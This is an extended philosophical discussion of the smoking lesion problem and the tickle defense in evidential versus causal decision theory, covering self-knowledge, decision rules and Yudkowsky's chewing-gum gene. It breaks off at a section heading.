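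By contrast, an agent who knows that she has the craving is certain to get cancer whether or not she smokes, and one who knows that she has no craving is certain to escape it. In both cases, the agent's beliefs and desires screen off the act from the outcome, although the common cause does not. The defense can thus work in some cases where the Markov condition fails at the common cause. It still needs the condition to hold at the act, where it amounts to the claim that whatever makes an agent choose one way rather than another, given her beliefs and desires, has no connection with the harm.

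Stated this way, the requirement also helps an evidentialist who is suspicious of causation. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, EDT needs only a model of which variables are correlated, while CDT needs a model of what would happen under interventions. An evidentialist could therefore replace both mental causation and the Markov condition with the single assumption that her beliefs and desires screen off her act from the outcome, and the derivation would then contain no causal terms. But she would still need a reason to believe the assumption, and the usual reason is the causal story about how lesions affect people.

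### From objective probabilities to the agent's own

Researchers usually state the Markov condition for objective probabilities, such as the frequencies with which people smoke and fall ill. EDT uses the agent's *credences*, her own degrees of belief. The tickle defense therefore has to connect the two, and it does so partly through Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, an agent who knows the objective chance of an event should have an equal credence in it, unless she has evidence about the outcome that the chance doesn't reflect. If the chances satisfy the Markov condition and the agent knows them, then her credences satisfy it too.

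An agent who does not know the chances needs more than this. Suppose that a smoker who knows she has a craving has read two conflicting surveys and thinks that each is as likely as the other to be right. According to the first, 90 per cent of people with cravings have the lesion and 90 per cent of them smoke. The second puts both figures at 10 per cent. In each survey, smoking and the lesion are independent among people with cravings, just as the Markov condition requires. But they are not independent in her credences, which average the two surveys:

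P(lesion | craving & smoke) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82

P(lesion | craving & abstain) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.18

Smoking is evidence for the first survey, and the first survey makes the lesion more likely. She therefore has a reason to abstain even if she is quite sure that the lesion acts only through desire. The example is extreme because she treats her own act as one more observation and has almost no other evidence. In the usual story, she has reliable statistics on thousands of people, so one more case would hardly change her view of the rates, and the problem is small. It could be more serious for someone who faces a new kind of choice with little data.

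She must also be willing to apply the statistics to herself. They describe people with a certain craving, few of whom were comparing evidential values when they smoked. If she thinks reflective people with the same craving smoke at a different rate, she can use that rate instead and the argument still works. But she must think the independence holds among reflective people too, meaning that those with the same beliefs and desires smoke equally often with or without the lesion.

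The agent doesn't have to be certain of these assumptions. Ahmed calculates how confident she has to be in them for EDT and CDT to agree. In a simple version of the calculation, she is 95 per cent sure of the mental causation premise, and if it were false, smoking would raise her probability of cancer by 0.4. If her act is not itself evidence about which mechanism is at work, the overall increase is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. That is well below the 0.1 at which EDT would forbid smoking in the earlier illustration. With the stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, the increase has to be below 0.001, so she would have to be more than 99.75 per cent sure of the premise.

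### Two meanings of "incoherent"

Treutlein and Oesterheld's conclusion that some common-cause problems are incoherent can mean two things. On the stronger reading, the description of the problem contradicts itself. In the description, smoking raises the agent's probability of cancer, and she believes the lesion acts only through her beliefs and desires. But if she satisfies the transparency premise and her credences obey the Markov condition, the derivation shows that smoking does not raise her probability of cancer. No set of credences can meet all these conditions, so there is no such agent for EDT to misadvise.

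This reading needs the strong premise that every agent who could fill the role knows their own desires. If only most agents did, a critic could remove the contradiction by choosing one who does not. Treutlein and Oesterheld therefore make self-knowledge a general feature of agents who follow EDT. But their explanation is more modest. They say that the problem stipulates beliefs and desires an agent would never have in a realistic version of it, which makes the problem unrealistic but not necessarily contradictory.

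*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reconstructs another of Ahmed's arguments for a contradiction, which uses a weaker transparency premise. Suppose EDT recommends not smoking, and the agent knows that smoking is the worse news and that, if she refrains, this will be her reason. By refraining, she learns only that she refrained because smoking was bad news. She may learn that she tends to follow EDT, but this has no bearing on whether she has the gene. Refraining is therefore irrelevant to whether she has the gene, and so is smoking, which contradicts the assumption that smoking is bad news.

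The argument's weak point is its claim about what she learns. If she refrains because smoking is bad news, she also learns that the news was bad *enough* to outweigh her wish to smoke. If she is unsure how strong that wish is, she could take this as a sign that it is weak, and so that she lacks the gene. The argument works if she already knows how much she wants to smoke, but then the original transparency premise would have worked just as well.

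Jeffrey later went further. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, which looks sound in each part but could never be built. To justify the same comparison for the smoking lesion, we would have to show that no combination of ignorance and unusual mechanisms could make the problem's assumptions consistent. The tickle defense shows only that they are inconsistent for an agent who satisfies its premises.

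On the weaker reading, the problem is consistent but doesn't distinguish EDT from CDT. The agent knows that smoking and cancer are correlated in the population, but she also knows what she wants. Given that knowledge, her smoking isn't further evidence that she will get cancer, so she should smoke according to EDT. This argument requires only that the premises be true of *her*. Ahmed's conclusion fits this reading better than the stronger one, since it is about what the agent takes her options to be evidence for.

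Much of the dispute between the two readings comes from the phrase "she knows that smoking and cancer are correlated". It could describe the statistics, which is compatible with the tickle defense, or it could mean that, given everything she knows, her credence in cancer is higher if she smokes, which rules out the defense's conclusion. Critics of EDT need the second meaning, but the usual story gives evidence only for the first. This may be part of why, as MacDermott and colleagues note, some philosophers question whether the smoking lesion is well defined.

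*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) reaches a conclusion like that of the weaker reading. It compares a genetically influenced choice to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor ensures that her prediction is correct by interfering with the agent's decision. It argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, agree in that version and therefore also in common-cause problems. It attributes this agreement to the cause's interference with the choice, whereas Eells and Ahmed derive it from what the agent knows about herself.

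The weaker reading is easier to defend and is enough to answer the usual objection, because EDT then gives the advice that critics want. But it leaves EDT open to new counterexamples. If a critic describes an agent who cannot tell what she wants, or a lesion that acts by another route, a defender who relies on the weaker reading cannot dismiss the case as contradictory. The defender has to work out what EDT recommends and decide whether that advice is wrong.

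### An agent who is certain what she will do

The more an agent knows about herself, the better she can predict her own choice. Suppose she knows all her beliefs and desires, and knows that she follows a deterministic decision rule, one that always leads from the same beliefs and desires to the same act. She can then work out that she will smoke, so her probability of abstaining is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a probability conditional on an act is defined only when the probability of the act is not 0, because that probability is the denominator of a ratio. Her probability of cancer given that she abstains is therefore undefined, and so is the evidential value of abstaining. As a result, EDT cannot recommend smoking over abstaining. CDT doesn't have this problem, because it uses the unconditional probabilities of the states.

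Weakening the transparency premise to Ahmed's version does not help. If the rule is deterministic, A is true for certain values of M and false for all the others. Given A, the probabilities of the values that lead to it must add up to 1. Under the transparency premise, learning A does not change the probability of any of these values, so they already added up to 1 beforehand, and P(A) = 1. An agent who knows that she follows a deterministic rule and satisfies the transparency premise exactly must therefore be certain of her act. She can remain uncertain only if something besides her beliefs and desires helps to determine what she does, or if transparency holds only approximately.

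The simplest reply is that she hasn't finished working out what to do. An agent can know her beliefs, her desires and her rule without yet knowing what they imply, just as someone can know the rules of arithmetic and two large numbers without knowing their product. While she is still calculating, both acts have some probability. Since she already knows her beliefs and desires, the result of the calculation would tell her nothing new about them, and the rest of the argument is unaffected. This reply departs from standard probability theory, which requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows logically from what she is certain of. It describes how people deliberate fairly well, but it fits less well in a theory of ideally rational agents.

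She might also allow for slips. Even if she has firmly decided to smoke, she could drop the cigarette or, as in one of Jeffrey's examples, have a cerebral haemorrhage first. The probability of abstaining is then tiny but not zero, so the ratio is defined. EDT's recommendation now depends on whether slips are correlated with the lesion, because even a very rare event can be strong evidence. In the earlier illustration, 69 per cent of people with cravings have the lesion. If a slip has a one-in-a-million chance with or without the lesion, then 69 per cent of those who slip also have it, and EDT favours smoking as before. If people with the lesion slip half as often as people without it, the share falls to 53 per cent, however rare slips are, and that fall is large enough for EDT to recommend abstaining.

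Sobel thought it would be hard to tell a believable story in which strokes or passing trucks were evidence about the state in question, and for most medical examples he seems right. But the reply from slips oddly makes the value of abstaining depend on what it would mean to abstain by *accident*, which most people don't consider when they wonder whether to give up smoking.

Another reply is to follow Karl Popper in treating conditional probability as basic, so that it is defined even when the condition has probability 0. The agent can then have a definite credence in cancer given that she abstains, even though she is certain that she won't. But the derivation moved from "the lesion makes no difference to the act" to "the act makes no difference to the lesion", and that step is reliable only when both acts have nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will smoke, the probability of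 smoking is 1 with or without the lesion, but her credence in the lesion could still be different on the supposition that she abstains. A defender who gives this reply has to assume separately that the agent's beliefs and desires would still screen off her act from the lesion under a supposition she is sure is false.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* discusses Ahmed's suggestion that an agent who did not know about her desire to smoke would find out about it by deliberating. As she decided to smoke, she would become confident that she was going to, and so would learn of the desire. The objection given there is that smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke. Certainty would remove the bad news, but it would also leave the value of abstaining undefined.

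This objection is convincing against an agent who learns of her desire only from her decision. It does not apply in the same way to an agent who has already noticed the craving, because smoking is no further evidence of the lesion whether she thinks she is 10 or 90 per cent likely to smoke. Huttegger reports that Eells and Jeffrey both described the end of deliberation as a state in which the agent is certain, or *almost* certain, what to do. If this agent is only almost certain, each option still has some probability, so both values remain defined. The same was true in the earlier illustration, where the smoking rate was 80 per cent. Some people with the craving abstained for reasons unrelated to the lesion, and the smoker could use their cases to work out her probability of cancer if she abstained.

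## An agent who does not know her own desires

In a 1985 sentence that Sobel quotes, Eells wrote that EDT gives correct advice if the decision maker appropriately "monitors" her deliberation, for example by knowing what her beliefs and desires are. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) gives a slightly weaker condition in its summary of the defense, requiring only that the agent be "fully-enough aware" of her beliefs and desires. Some smokers would fail even this condition. Someone who has smoked after dinner for twenty years may not know whether she wants the cigarette or is only used to having it.

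### Lewis's reply

In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis conceded to the tickle defense that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents. We can ask what it would be rational for such an agent to do, and whether her way of deciding will lead her to do it. She might face a Newcomb problem because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or because she cannot tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. The second possibility directly challenges the transparency premise.

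The smoker who has not yet asked herself whether she has a craving is an agent of this sort. With the earlier figures, EDT values smoking at −37.1 and abstaining at −7.7 for her, so it recommends abstaining. Lewis would say that she should smoke because, whether or not she knows about her craving, abstaining cannot remove a lesion she already has.

A defender of EDT could reply that assuming that agents know their own desires may be another harmless idealization. Standard probability theory already requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth. Nobody is, but we don't reject EDT because people make mistakes in logic.

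The comparison fails at an important point, though. Unlike an agent who doubts a logical truth, an agent who doubts whether she wants a cigarette doesn't thereby break the rules of probability, since her wanting one is a contingent fact. EDT therefore already gives her a recommendation, and calling her less than ideal doesn't make that recommendation any better. To exclude her, a defender must argue that ignorance of one's own desires is itself irrational.

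### Whether using a decision rule requires self-knowledge

Ahmed suggests such an argument, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich. It holds that an agent could not *apply* the rules of decision theory without full information about her credences and utilities. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls this a confusion. An agent who doesn't know her utilities may well be unable to calculate the expected utility of her options. But the theory requires only that she choose an act that maximizes expected utility, given the beliefs and desires she actually has. She doesn't have to know that she is doing so, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Schwarz finds it easy to imagine an agent who always meets this requirement but knows nothing about her own beliefs and desires.

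He adds a point against Ahmed in particular. Earlier in his book, Ahmed invites readers to think of beliefs and desires as nothing more than a complicated summary of a person's preferences. This view relies on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, under which anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms counts as having credences and utilities. None of these axioms requires the person to know what she prefers.

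Horwich's idea has more force as a claim about guidance. Many philosophers want a decision theory that an agent can use, and she cannot use facts that are hidden from her. On this view, a smoker who cannot tell what she wants cannot use EDT. But this would be an awkward way to defend EDT, because it would leave her with CDT, which she can easily use. Smoking is better for her with or without cancer, so to follow CDT she only has to know that she would rather smoke. To follow EDT, she also has to know how much she values the cigarette compared with avoiding cancer.

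Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that nobody has complete self-knowledge. They use the philosopher Timothy Williamson's term *luminous* for a condition that an agent can know to hold whenever it holds. Our credences are not luminous, they say, because no one can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. EDT would therefore apply to no one if it applied only to agents with complete self-knowledge.

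Tiny errors like these barely weaken the tickle defense, since an act is hardly evidence about the ninth decimal place of a credence. Isaacs and Levinstein's everyday examples are a bigger problem for it. Some people think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. They learn something about what they want from eating it. Schwarz points out that, according to many popular psychological theories, desires we are unaware of drive much of what we do. A case with such a desire is therefore not obviously unrealistic.

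Another argument, from the philosophy of mind, holds that rational agents must have some self-knowledge. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out a version that Sydney Shoemaker published in 1988. A rational creature revises its beliefs and desires in response to experience and tries to keep them consistent. To remove an inconsistency rationally, it has to know what its beliefs and desires are. It therefore cannot be "self-blind", meaning unable to know its own mind except as an outsider would. The notes give the objection that such revision could happen automatically, without the creature's awareness, which is close to Schwarz's point about maximizing. Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument rules out only someone with no inner access at all. A smoker could keep her beliefs consistent and still be only 60 per cent sure that she has a craving.

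Self-knowledge may be easier to achieve in an artificial agent. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Fallenstein doubts that the smoking lesion is a good argument against EDT, because an AI system would know its own utility function and so would know whether it valued "smoking". If it took this fact into account, it would choose correctly. But a system might not take it into account, because a program can maximize a utility function without having any credence about which function it is maximizing. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a robot, Hal, whose builder cannot make him certain of his own credences and utilities.

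### How much self-knowledge is enough

The smoker doesn't need to be certain that she has a craving, or certain that she doesn't. Let q be her credence that she has one, and keep the other figures as before. People with the craving smoke at a rate of 0.8 and people without it at 0.1, so by Bayes's theorem

P(craving | smoke) = 0.8q / (0.1 + 0.7q)

P(craving | abstain) = 0.2q / (0.9 − 0.7q)

Her probability of cancer is 0.626 if she has the craving and 0.034 if she doesn't, a difference of 0.592. Smoking therefore raises her probability of cancer by

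0.592 × [P(craving | smoke) − P(craving | abstain)] = 0.592 × 0.7q(1 − q) / [(0.1 + 0.7q)(0.9 − 0.7q)]

As before, EDT recommends abstaining when this increase is more than 0.1. Setting the increase equal to 0.1 gives a quadratic equation in q with solutions of about 0.026 and 0.955, so EDT recommends abstaining when her credence in the craving is between these two values.

| Credence that she has the craving | P(cancer given smoke) | P(cancer given abstain) | Increase | EDT recommends |
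|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.043 | Smoking |
| 0.10 | 0.313 | 0.048 | 0.264 | Abstaining |
| 0.50 | 0.560 | 0.142 | 0.419 | Abstaining |
| 0.90 | 0.618 | 0.429 | 0.189 | Abstaining |
| 0.99 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.025 | Smoking |

Even fairly accurate introspection may not be enough for the tickle defense to work. Suppose that an agent correctly detects whether she has the craving 95 per cent of the time, whether or she has it or not, and that she starts from the population rate of 0.26. If she seems to find no craving, her credence that she has one falls to about 0.02, and EDT recommends smoking. If she seems to find one, her credence rises only to about 0.87, and EDT still recommends abstaining. For EDT to recommend smoking in this case too, she would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. A person who feels the tickle therefore needs more accurate introspection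 than a person who doesn't, because most people don't have the craving.

The range depends on the stakes. With the amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an increase of 0.001 in her probability of cancer is enough for EDT to forbid smoking, so EDT would recommend it only if she were about 99.96 per cent sure that she had the craving or 99.98 per cent sure that she didn't. The range also depends on how much the craving affects behaviour. If half of the people with cravings smoked and 40 per cent of the others did, smoking would never raise her probability of cancer by more than about 0.06. EDT would then recommend smoking at the original stakes even if she had no idea what she wanted.

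The result of this calculation depends on her confidence, whether or not she is right. A smoker who has the craving but is 99 per cent sure that she doesn't is in the first row of the table, and EDT recommends smoking to her as well. The general argument also requires only that her act not change her credences about her desires. Ahmed states his transparency premise in terms of knowledge, but the argument would work equally well if she were confident but mistaken.

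EDT sometimes recommends that an unsure smoker not check whether she has the craving. Suppose she treats "abstain without checking" as a single option and takes abstaining to be as good a sign as before. That option has a value of −7.7. If she checks, she will smoke whatever she finds, which has a value of −52.6 with the craving and 6.6 without it, or −8.8 when weighted by their probabilities. EDT therefore favours staying ignorant, and she would give up about one unit of utility to avoid checking. Isaacs and Levinstein note that followers of EDT will sometimes give up utility to avoid information. But if she already knows that she would abstain without checking, abstaining gives her no further good news, and checking is better by the full 10 units.

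### Ahmed's argument from a weaker premise

Ahmed's argument that the smoking lesion case is self-contradictory seems to require much less self-knowledge. The agent only has to know that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that, if she abstains, she will do so for this reason.

The first thing she has to know is that smoking is worse news overall, which depends on how much she wants to smoke. In the earlier illustration, smoking raises the unsure agent's probability of cancer by about 0.39, which by itself lowers her expected utility by about 39 units. Smoking is therefore worse news overall for someone who values it at 10 units and better news for someone who values it at 50. An agent who knows that smoking is worse news overall also knows that she values it at less than about 39 units. If the gene usually makes people value smoking more than that, she already has good evidence that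 she lacks the gene.

Schwarz isn't sure he follows Ahmed's reasoning, but he thinks it raises a good question about the smoking lesion. For smoking to be a sign of the gene, an agent who doesn't know her desires must also think that she is more likely to smoke if she has the gene, and the story has to explain why.

If the gene produced a desire that made people smoke without any reasoning, it could just as well produce the smoking directly, and the example would be a less convincing test of rational choice. Schwarz therefore assumes that the gene makes smoking rational for those who have it, while those who lack it can rationally abstain. This is easy to arrange by CDT's standard of rationality, since a mild liking for cigarettes is enough to make smoking rational. It is harder by EDT's standard. If the gene gave people only a mild liking, and nobody could tell whether they had it, EDT might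 recommend abstaining both to people with the gene and to people without it. Smoking would then not be a sign of the gene among people who followed EDT.

### Smoking Lesion 2

Schwarz solves this problem by making the desire much stronger. In his Smoking Lesion 2 case, the agent believes that a gene causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay healthy. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent in fact lacks the gene. She slightly prefers smoking to abstaining and strongly prefers not to get cancer, but she doesn't know she has these preferences.

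Some invented numbers help show that the story can work. Suppose one person in five has the gene, and the probability of cancer is 0.9 for those who have it and 0.01 for everyone else. Cancer subtracts 100 units. Smoking adds 200 for people with the gene and 10 for those without it. Suppose also that the agent expects everyone with the gene to smoke and everyone without it to abstain. Smoking is then a sure sign of the gene, and the evidential values are as follows.

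| | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 200 − 90 = 110 | −1 |
| Without the gene | 10 − 90 = −80 | −1 |

EDT recommends smoking to people with the gene and abstaining to people without it, which is what the agent expected each group to do. She can therefore believe that EDT is correct and that everyone, including her, follows it, while still regarding smoking as terrible news. She lacks the gene, so EDT recommends that she abstain, whereas CDT recommends that she smoke.

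However, the same population could behave differently and still follow EDT. Suppose the agent expects everyone to smoke, apart from a few people who abstain by accident and are as likely as anyone else to have the gene. Her probability of cancer is then 0.188 whatever she does. For people without the gene, smoking is worth −8.8 and abstaining −18.8, so EDT recommends smoking, and people with the gene have even more reason to smoke. Her expectation is again correct. The details Schwarz adds therefore do not settle whether smoking is bad news. For it to be bad news, we also have to assume that the agent expects people without the gene to abstain. They abstain only because smoking is a bad sign, and it is a bad sign only because they abstain. This is circular but not contradictory, and good statistics on who smokes could lead her to expect them to abstain.

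Ahmed's argument doesn't work against Smoking Lesion 2 because the agent doesn't know that smoking is worse news for her. Smoking would be better news if she had the gene, and she can't tell whether she has it. If she knew smoking was worse news, she could infer that she lacked the gene, and smoking would stop being bad news. Ahmed is therefore right that nobody in this story could know that smoking is worse news for her. But smoking can be worse news by the agent's own credences and utilities without her knowing it, and EDT's recommendation depends only on those credences and utilities.

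Schwarz says that the case looks coherent to him, though he isn't fully convinced. The numbers above support its coherence, but they also show how strange the agent's ignorance has to be. People with the gene want to smoke so badly that they would accept cancer, so she must have failed to notice that she has no such desire. She also can't work out her own evidential values in the ordinary way. If she arrived at −80 for smoking, she would have used 10 as the value of a cigarette, not 200, and she could infer that she didn't have the gene. She must follow EDT without seeing what goes into the calculation. Schwarz's view of what decision theory requires allows for such an agent, but she is unlike the person most readers imagine, who decides by weighing a cigarette against the risk of cancer.

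The case shows that EDT and CDT can disagree about a common cause that acts only through desire, but it is less clear that EDT's advice is obviously wrong. Readers know that the agent lacks the gene and so has almost nothing to fear from smoking. She doesn't know this, and some of the readers' confidence that she should smoke may come from information that she lacks. A causal decision theorist can still argue that smoking is better for her with or without the gene, but this is the familiar dominance argument, and an evidentialist who rejects it in Newcomb's problem could reject it here.

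### Learning about a desire by deliberating

Ahmed suggests that the agent will discover her desire by deliberating. Schwarz objects that smoking remains bad news until she is certain of her choice, and the first smoking illustration supports the objection. Before she deliberates, the agent gives herself a 28 per cent chance of smoking and a 26 per cent chance of having the craving. If she becomes 90 per cent confident that she will smoke, and learns nothing else, her credence in the craving rises to about 0.67. Yet her probability of cancer is still 0.47 if she smokes and 0.08 if she abstains, and it would be the same at 99.9 per cent confidence. Her growing confidence raises the probability that she is a smoker, but it doesn't change the proportion of smokers or abstainers who have the lesion.

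Deliberation can do better if it shows her something besides what she is likely to do. Suppose she leans towards abstaining and feels a pang at the thought of going without. The pang is evidence of the craving itself, and if it raises her credence above 0.955, EDT will recommend smoking while she is still free to choose. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* suggests that an agent may learn her beliefs and desires in this way, by observing how her deliberation develops. Ahmed's suggestion is plausible for smokers who have such reactions and notice them, but some smokers may not.

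### A version of EDT that does not require self-knowledge

Isaacs and Levinstein would change the theory instead. They call an agent's credences, utilities and available acts her *decision situation*. What they call *self-confident* EDT evaluates each act using her credences conditional on the decision situation she is actually in, even if she doesn't know that she is in it. If D is the proposition that describes that situation, the value of an act becomes

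V*(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A & D) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Isaacs and Levinstein motivate the change with a bet. Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, but she is only 50 per cent confident that this is her credence. She is offered a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is not 0.5 and loses her $1 if it is. The bet has an expected gain of 50 cents, so standard decision theory, whether evidential or causal, recommends taking it. Yet she is bound to lose, because the beliefs on which that recommendation is based include her credence of 0.5 in rain. By contrast, someone with exactly Jane's beliefs and desires could win a bet on the weather. They conclude that a good theory should never recommend an act that the agent's own decision situation guarantees will fail.

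Their example is Susan, a smoker who knows that she would rather smoke than not. She is offered a Camel, but she isn't sure whether she prefers Camels to Marlboros. She believes that one of these preferences goes with a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which one she believes it is. In fact, she prefers Camels and believes that this is the preference linked to the condition. Accepting the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so under standard EDT she should refuse it. Self-confident EDT takes her actual preference as given, so accepting the cigarette is no further evidence about it, and she should smoke.

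Susan can work out this second recommendation despite her ignorance, because whichever brand she prefers, and whichever preference she thinks is dangerous, smoking is better once those facts are fixed. She has a harder time working out what standard EDT recommends, because that depends on credences she isn't sure she has. Self-confident EDT also recommends smoking to the agent in Smoking Lesion 2, because given her actual, rather mild desire to smoke, she almost certainly lacks the gene.

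Isaacs and Levinstein accept some strange consequences of the proposal. A self-confident agent would bet her life against a nickel that her decision situation is what it in fact is, even while she expected to lose. They reply that an agent who doesn't know her own mind cannot fully understand the advice of any decision theory, so she may as well have advice that wins. One could also ask why the theory may use her hidden desires but not her height or whether she has the lesion. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that every decision theory already takes credences, utilities and available acts as inputs, while the other facts would have to be added.

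That answer is reasonable, but self-confident EDT replaces the theory that Lewis criticized. Adopting it means accepting that standard EDT gives bad advice to people who don't know their own desires. It also helps with the smoking lesion only if the craving is part of how much the agent values smoking. If the craving makes her reach for a cigarette without making her value smoking more, it isn't part of her utilities, and smoking can still be evidence that she has it.

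## Causes that act on the decision rule or on the carrying out of a choice

A hidden cause can affect what a person does without changing her beliefs or desires. It can shape the decision rule that takes her from those beliefs and desires to a choice, or it can affect whether she carries out the choice. For example, a craving might make a smoker reach for a cigarette without changing what she believes or wants. The mental causation premise would then be false, and her act could give her new evidence about the lesion however well she knew her own desires.

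### A gene that affects whether an intention succeeds

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz describes a case suggested by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. For example, people without the gene might tend to get distracted while they look for a lighter. Two people with the same desires could then make the same decision, and the one who ended up smoking would be more likely to have the gene.

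Ahmed replies in a footnote that such an agent's options are really something like trying to smoke and not trying, rather than smoking and not smoking. Trying isn't evidence of the gene, even if smoking is, so EDT recommends that she try. Schwarz agrees with this reply.

Some invented figures show how much depends on how her options are described. Suppose one person in five has the gene, and the probability of cancer is 0.9 with it and 0.01 without it. Half of the people with the gene try to smoke, and so do half of those without it. An attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time for people with the gene and 50 per cent for everyone else, and nobody smokes without trying. As before, smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

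| Option | Probability of the gene | Probability of cancer | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.31 | 0.29 | −18.6 |
| Not smoke | 0.15 | 0.15 | −14.8 |
| Try to smoke | 0.20 | 0.19 | −13.0 |
| Not try | 0.20 | 0.19 | −18.8 |

EDT favours not smoking with the first pair of options and trying to smoke with the second. An attempt is worth 5.8 units more than no attempt, because it succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If it succeeds, she will be sorry to learn that she is now more likely to have the gene, but she could not choose whether it would succeed.

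Ahmed's reply needs a general account of what counts as an option. Without one, it could look like an ad hoc way to redescribe any act that turns out to be bad news. A reasonable account is that an option must be something the agent can expect to do if she decides to do it. Smoking fails this test in van Fraassen's case, because the agent may well try to smoke and not succeed, especially if she lacks the gene. In the usual smoking lesion case, anyone who decides to smoke can do so, so the defender has no grounds for changing the options.

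The reply also requires that trying be unrelated to the gene. If the gene made people persist longer, persistent trying would be evidence of the gene, and the defender would have to move to an earlier option, such as starting to try. The decision itself is the earliest option, so the defender has nothing earlier to move to if the gene influences what the agent decides without influencing her beliefs or desires.

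### Prediction and interference

Talbott's 1987 paper, *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems*, treats a genetically influenced choice as one that a predictor forces on the agent rather than merely foresees.

An example shows why interference might matter. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put the million in the closed box. In 80 per cent of cases, she then makes the agent take only the closed box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. In the other 20 per cent, she lets the agent choose, and half of these agents take one box. Overall, 90 per cent of those who take one box get the million, compared with 10 per cent of those who take both. A predictor who is right nine times in ten would produce the same figures, so the results alone don't show whether the predictor interfered.

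But the agent's deliberation matters only when the predictor does not interfere, and in those cases the coin gives her a 50% chance of the million whatever she chooses. The correlation comes entirely from the other cases, in which her reasoning has no effect. If she evaluates her options on the assumption that the choice is hers, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both.

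Van Fraassen's gene fits this description well, because it acts after people deliberate and affects whether they do what they decided to do. The ordinary smoking lesion fits less well. A person who smokes because she has a craving and sees no reason not to is doing what she decided to do, and the lesion has only supplied one of her reasons. The tickle defense can explain why EDT permits her to smoke while still treating her smoking as a choice.

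A gene that influences the decision rule is harder to classify. If it made people incapable of following certain arguments, we might call that interference. But education also influences how people reason, and we don't usually conclude that an educated person's choices are not her own. An agent who decides by thinking, however her genes and teachers have shaped her thinking, still needs advice about what to do.

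### The chewing-gum gene

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses chewing gum as his example instead of smoking, because the fact that smoking does cause cancer is distracting. A study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A later study finds that most chewers have a gene called CGTA, and reports the death rates separately for people with and without it.

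| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum therefore protects people whether or not they have the gene. It lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points among those who have it and by 3 points among those who don't. Chewers die more often because so many of them have the gene. (The two studies don't quite agree. The death rate for all chewers must lie between 8 and 89 per cent, so it can't be 90, and the rate for everyone else can't be below 11. This doesn't affect the argument.)

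Even a modest correlation makes EDT seem to forbid chewing gum. If 30 per cent of the people who don't chew have the gene, chewing is worse news than not chewing once more than about 36 per cent of chewers have it. The advice also looks worse than in the smoking lesion case, because a person who refuses gum gives up a treatment for the disease she fears rather than a pleasure.

In Yudkowsky's story, the researchers suggest that natural selection gave people with CGTA a tendency to chew gum because chewing protects them. The gene therefore probably works through a liking for gum, since natural selection could produce such a liking over many generations but could hardly have produced a response to a medical study published last year. So the tickle defense applies to the story as he tells it. Someone who has never much wanted gum and takes it up only because she read the table has no reason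 to see her choice as a sign of the gene.

To get around the tickle defense, we have to change the story so that everyone likes gum equally and has read both studies, and the gene affects how people reason about the studies.

### A gene that favours one decision rule

Suppose that half the population has CGTA. Let it incline people towards CDT, so that 80 per cent of those with the gene follow CDT and 20 per cent follow EDT, while the proportions are reversed among everyone else. Everyone wants only to avoid dying of an abscess. If followers of CDT chew and followers of EDT don't, then 80 per cent of chewers have the gene and only 20 per cent of the others do. The probabilities of death are

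P(death | chew) = 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.73

P(death | not chew) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.11 ≈ 0.29

EDT recommends not chewing, which is what we assumed its followers would do, so the assumption is consistent.

If the gene inclines people towards EDT instead, the same assumption is self-defeating. With the percentages reversed, the probability of death would be about 0.24 for those who chew and 0.81 for those who don't. Chewing would then be evidence of a lower risk of death as well as good for the throat, so followers of EDT would start to chew. Followers of both theories would then chew, and the correlation would disappear. In this example, therefore, a gene for EDT cannot create a lasting disagreement between the two theories as a gene for CDT can.

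Even a gene for CDT doesn't have to make EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose an agent expects followers of both rules to chew, apart from a few who forget to buy gum and are as likely as anyone else to have the gene. Her probability of death is then 0.485 if she chews and 0.55 if she doesn't, so EDT also recommends chewing. As in Smoking Lesion 2, where the desire was hidden, people following EDT could sustain either of two patterns of behaviour. There has to be some reason why they settled into the one in which chewing is bad news.

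### Why Eells and Ahmed set this route aside

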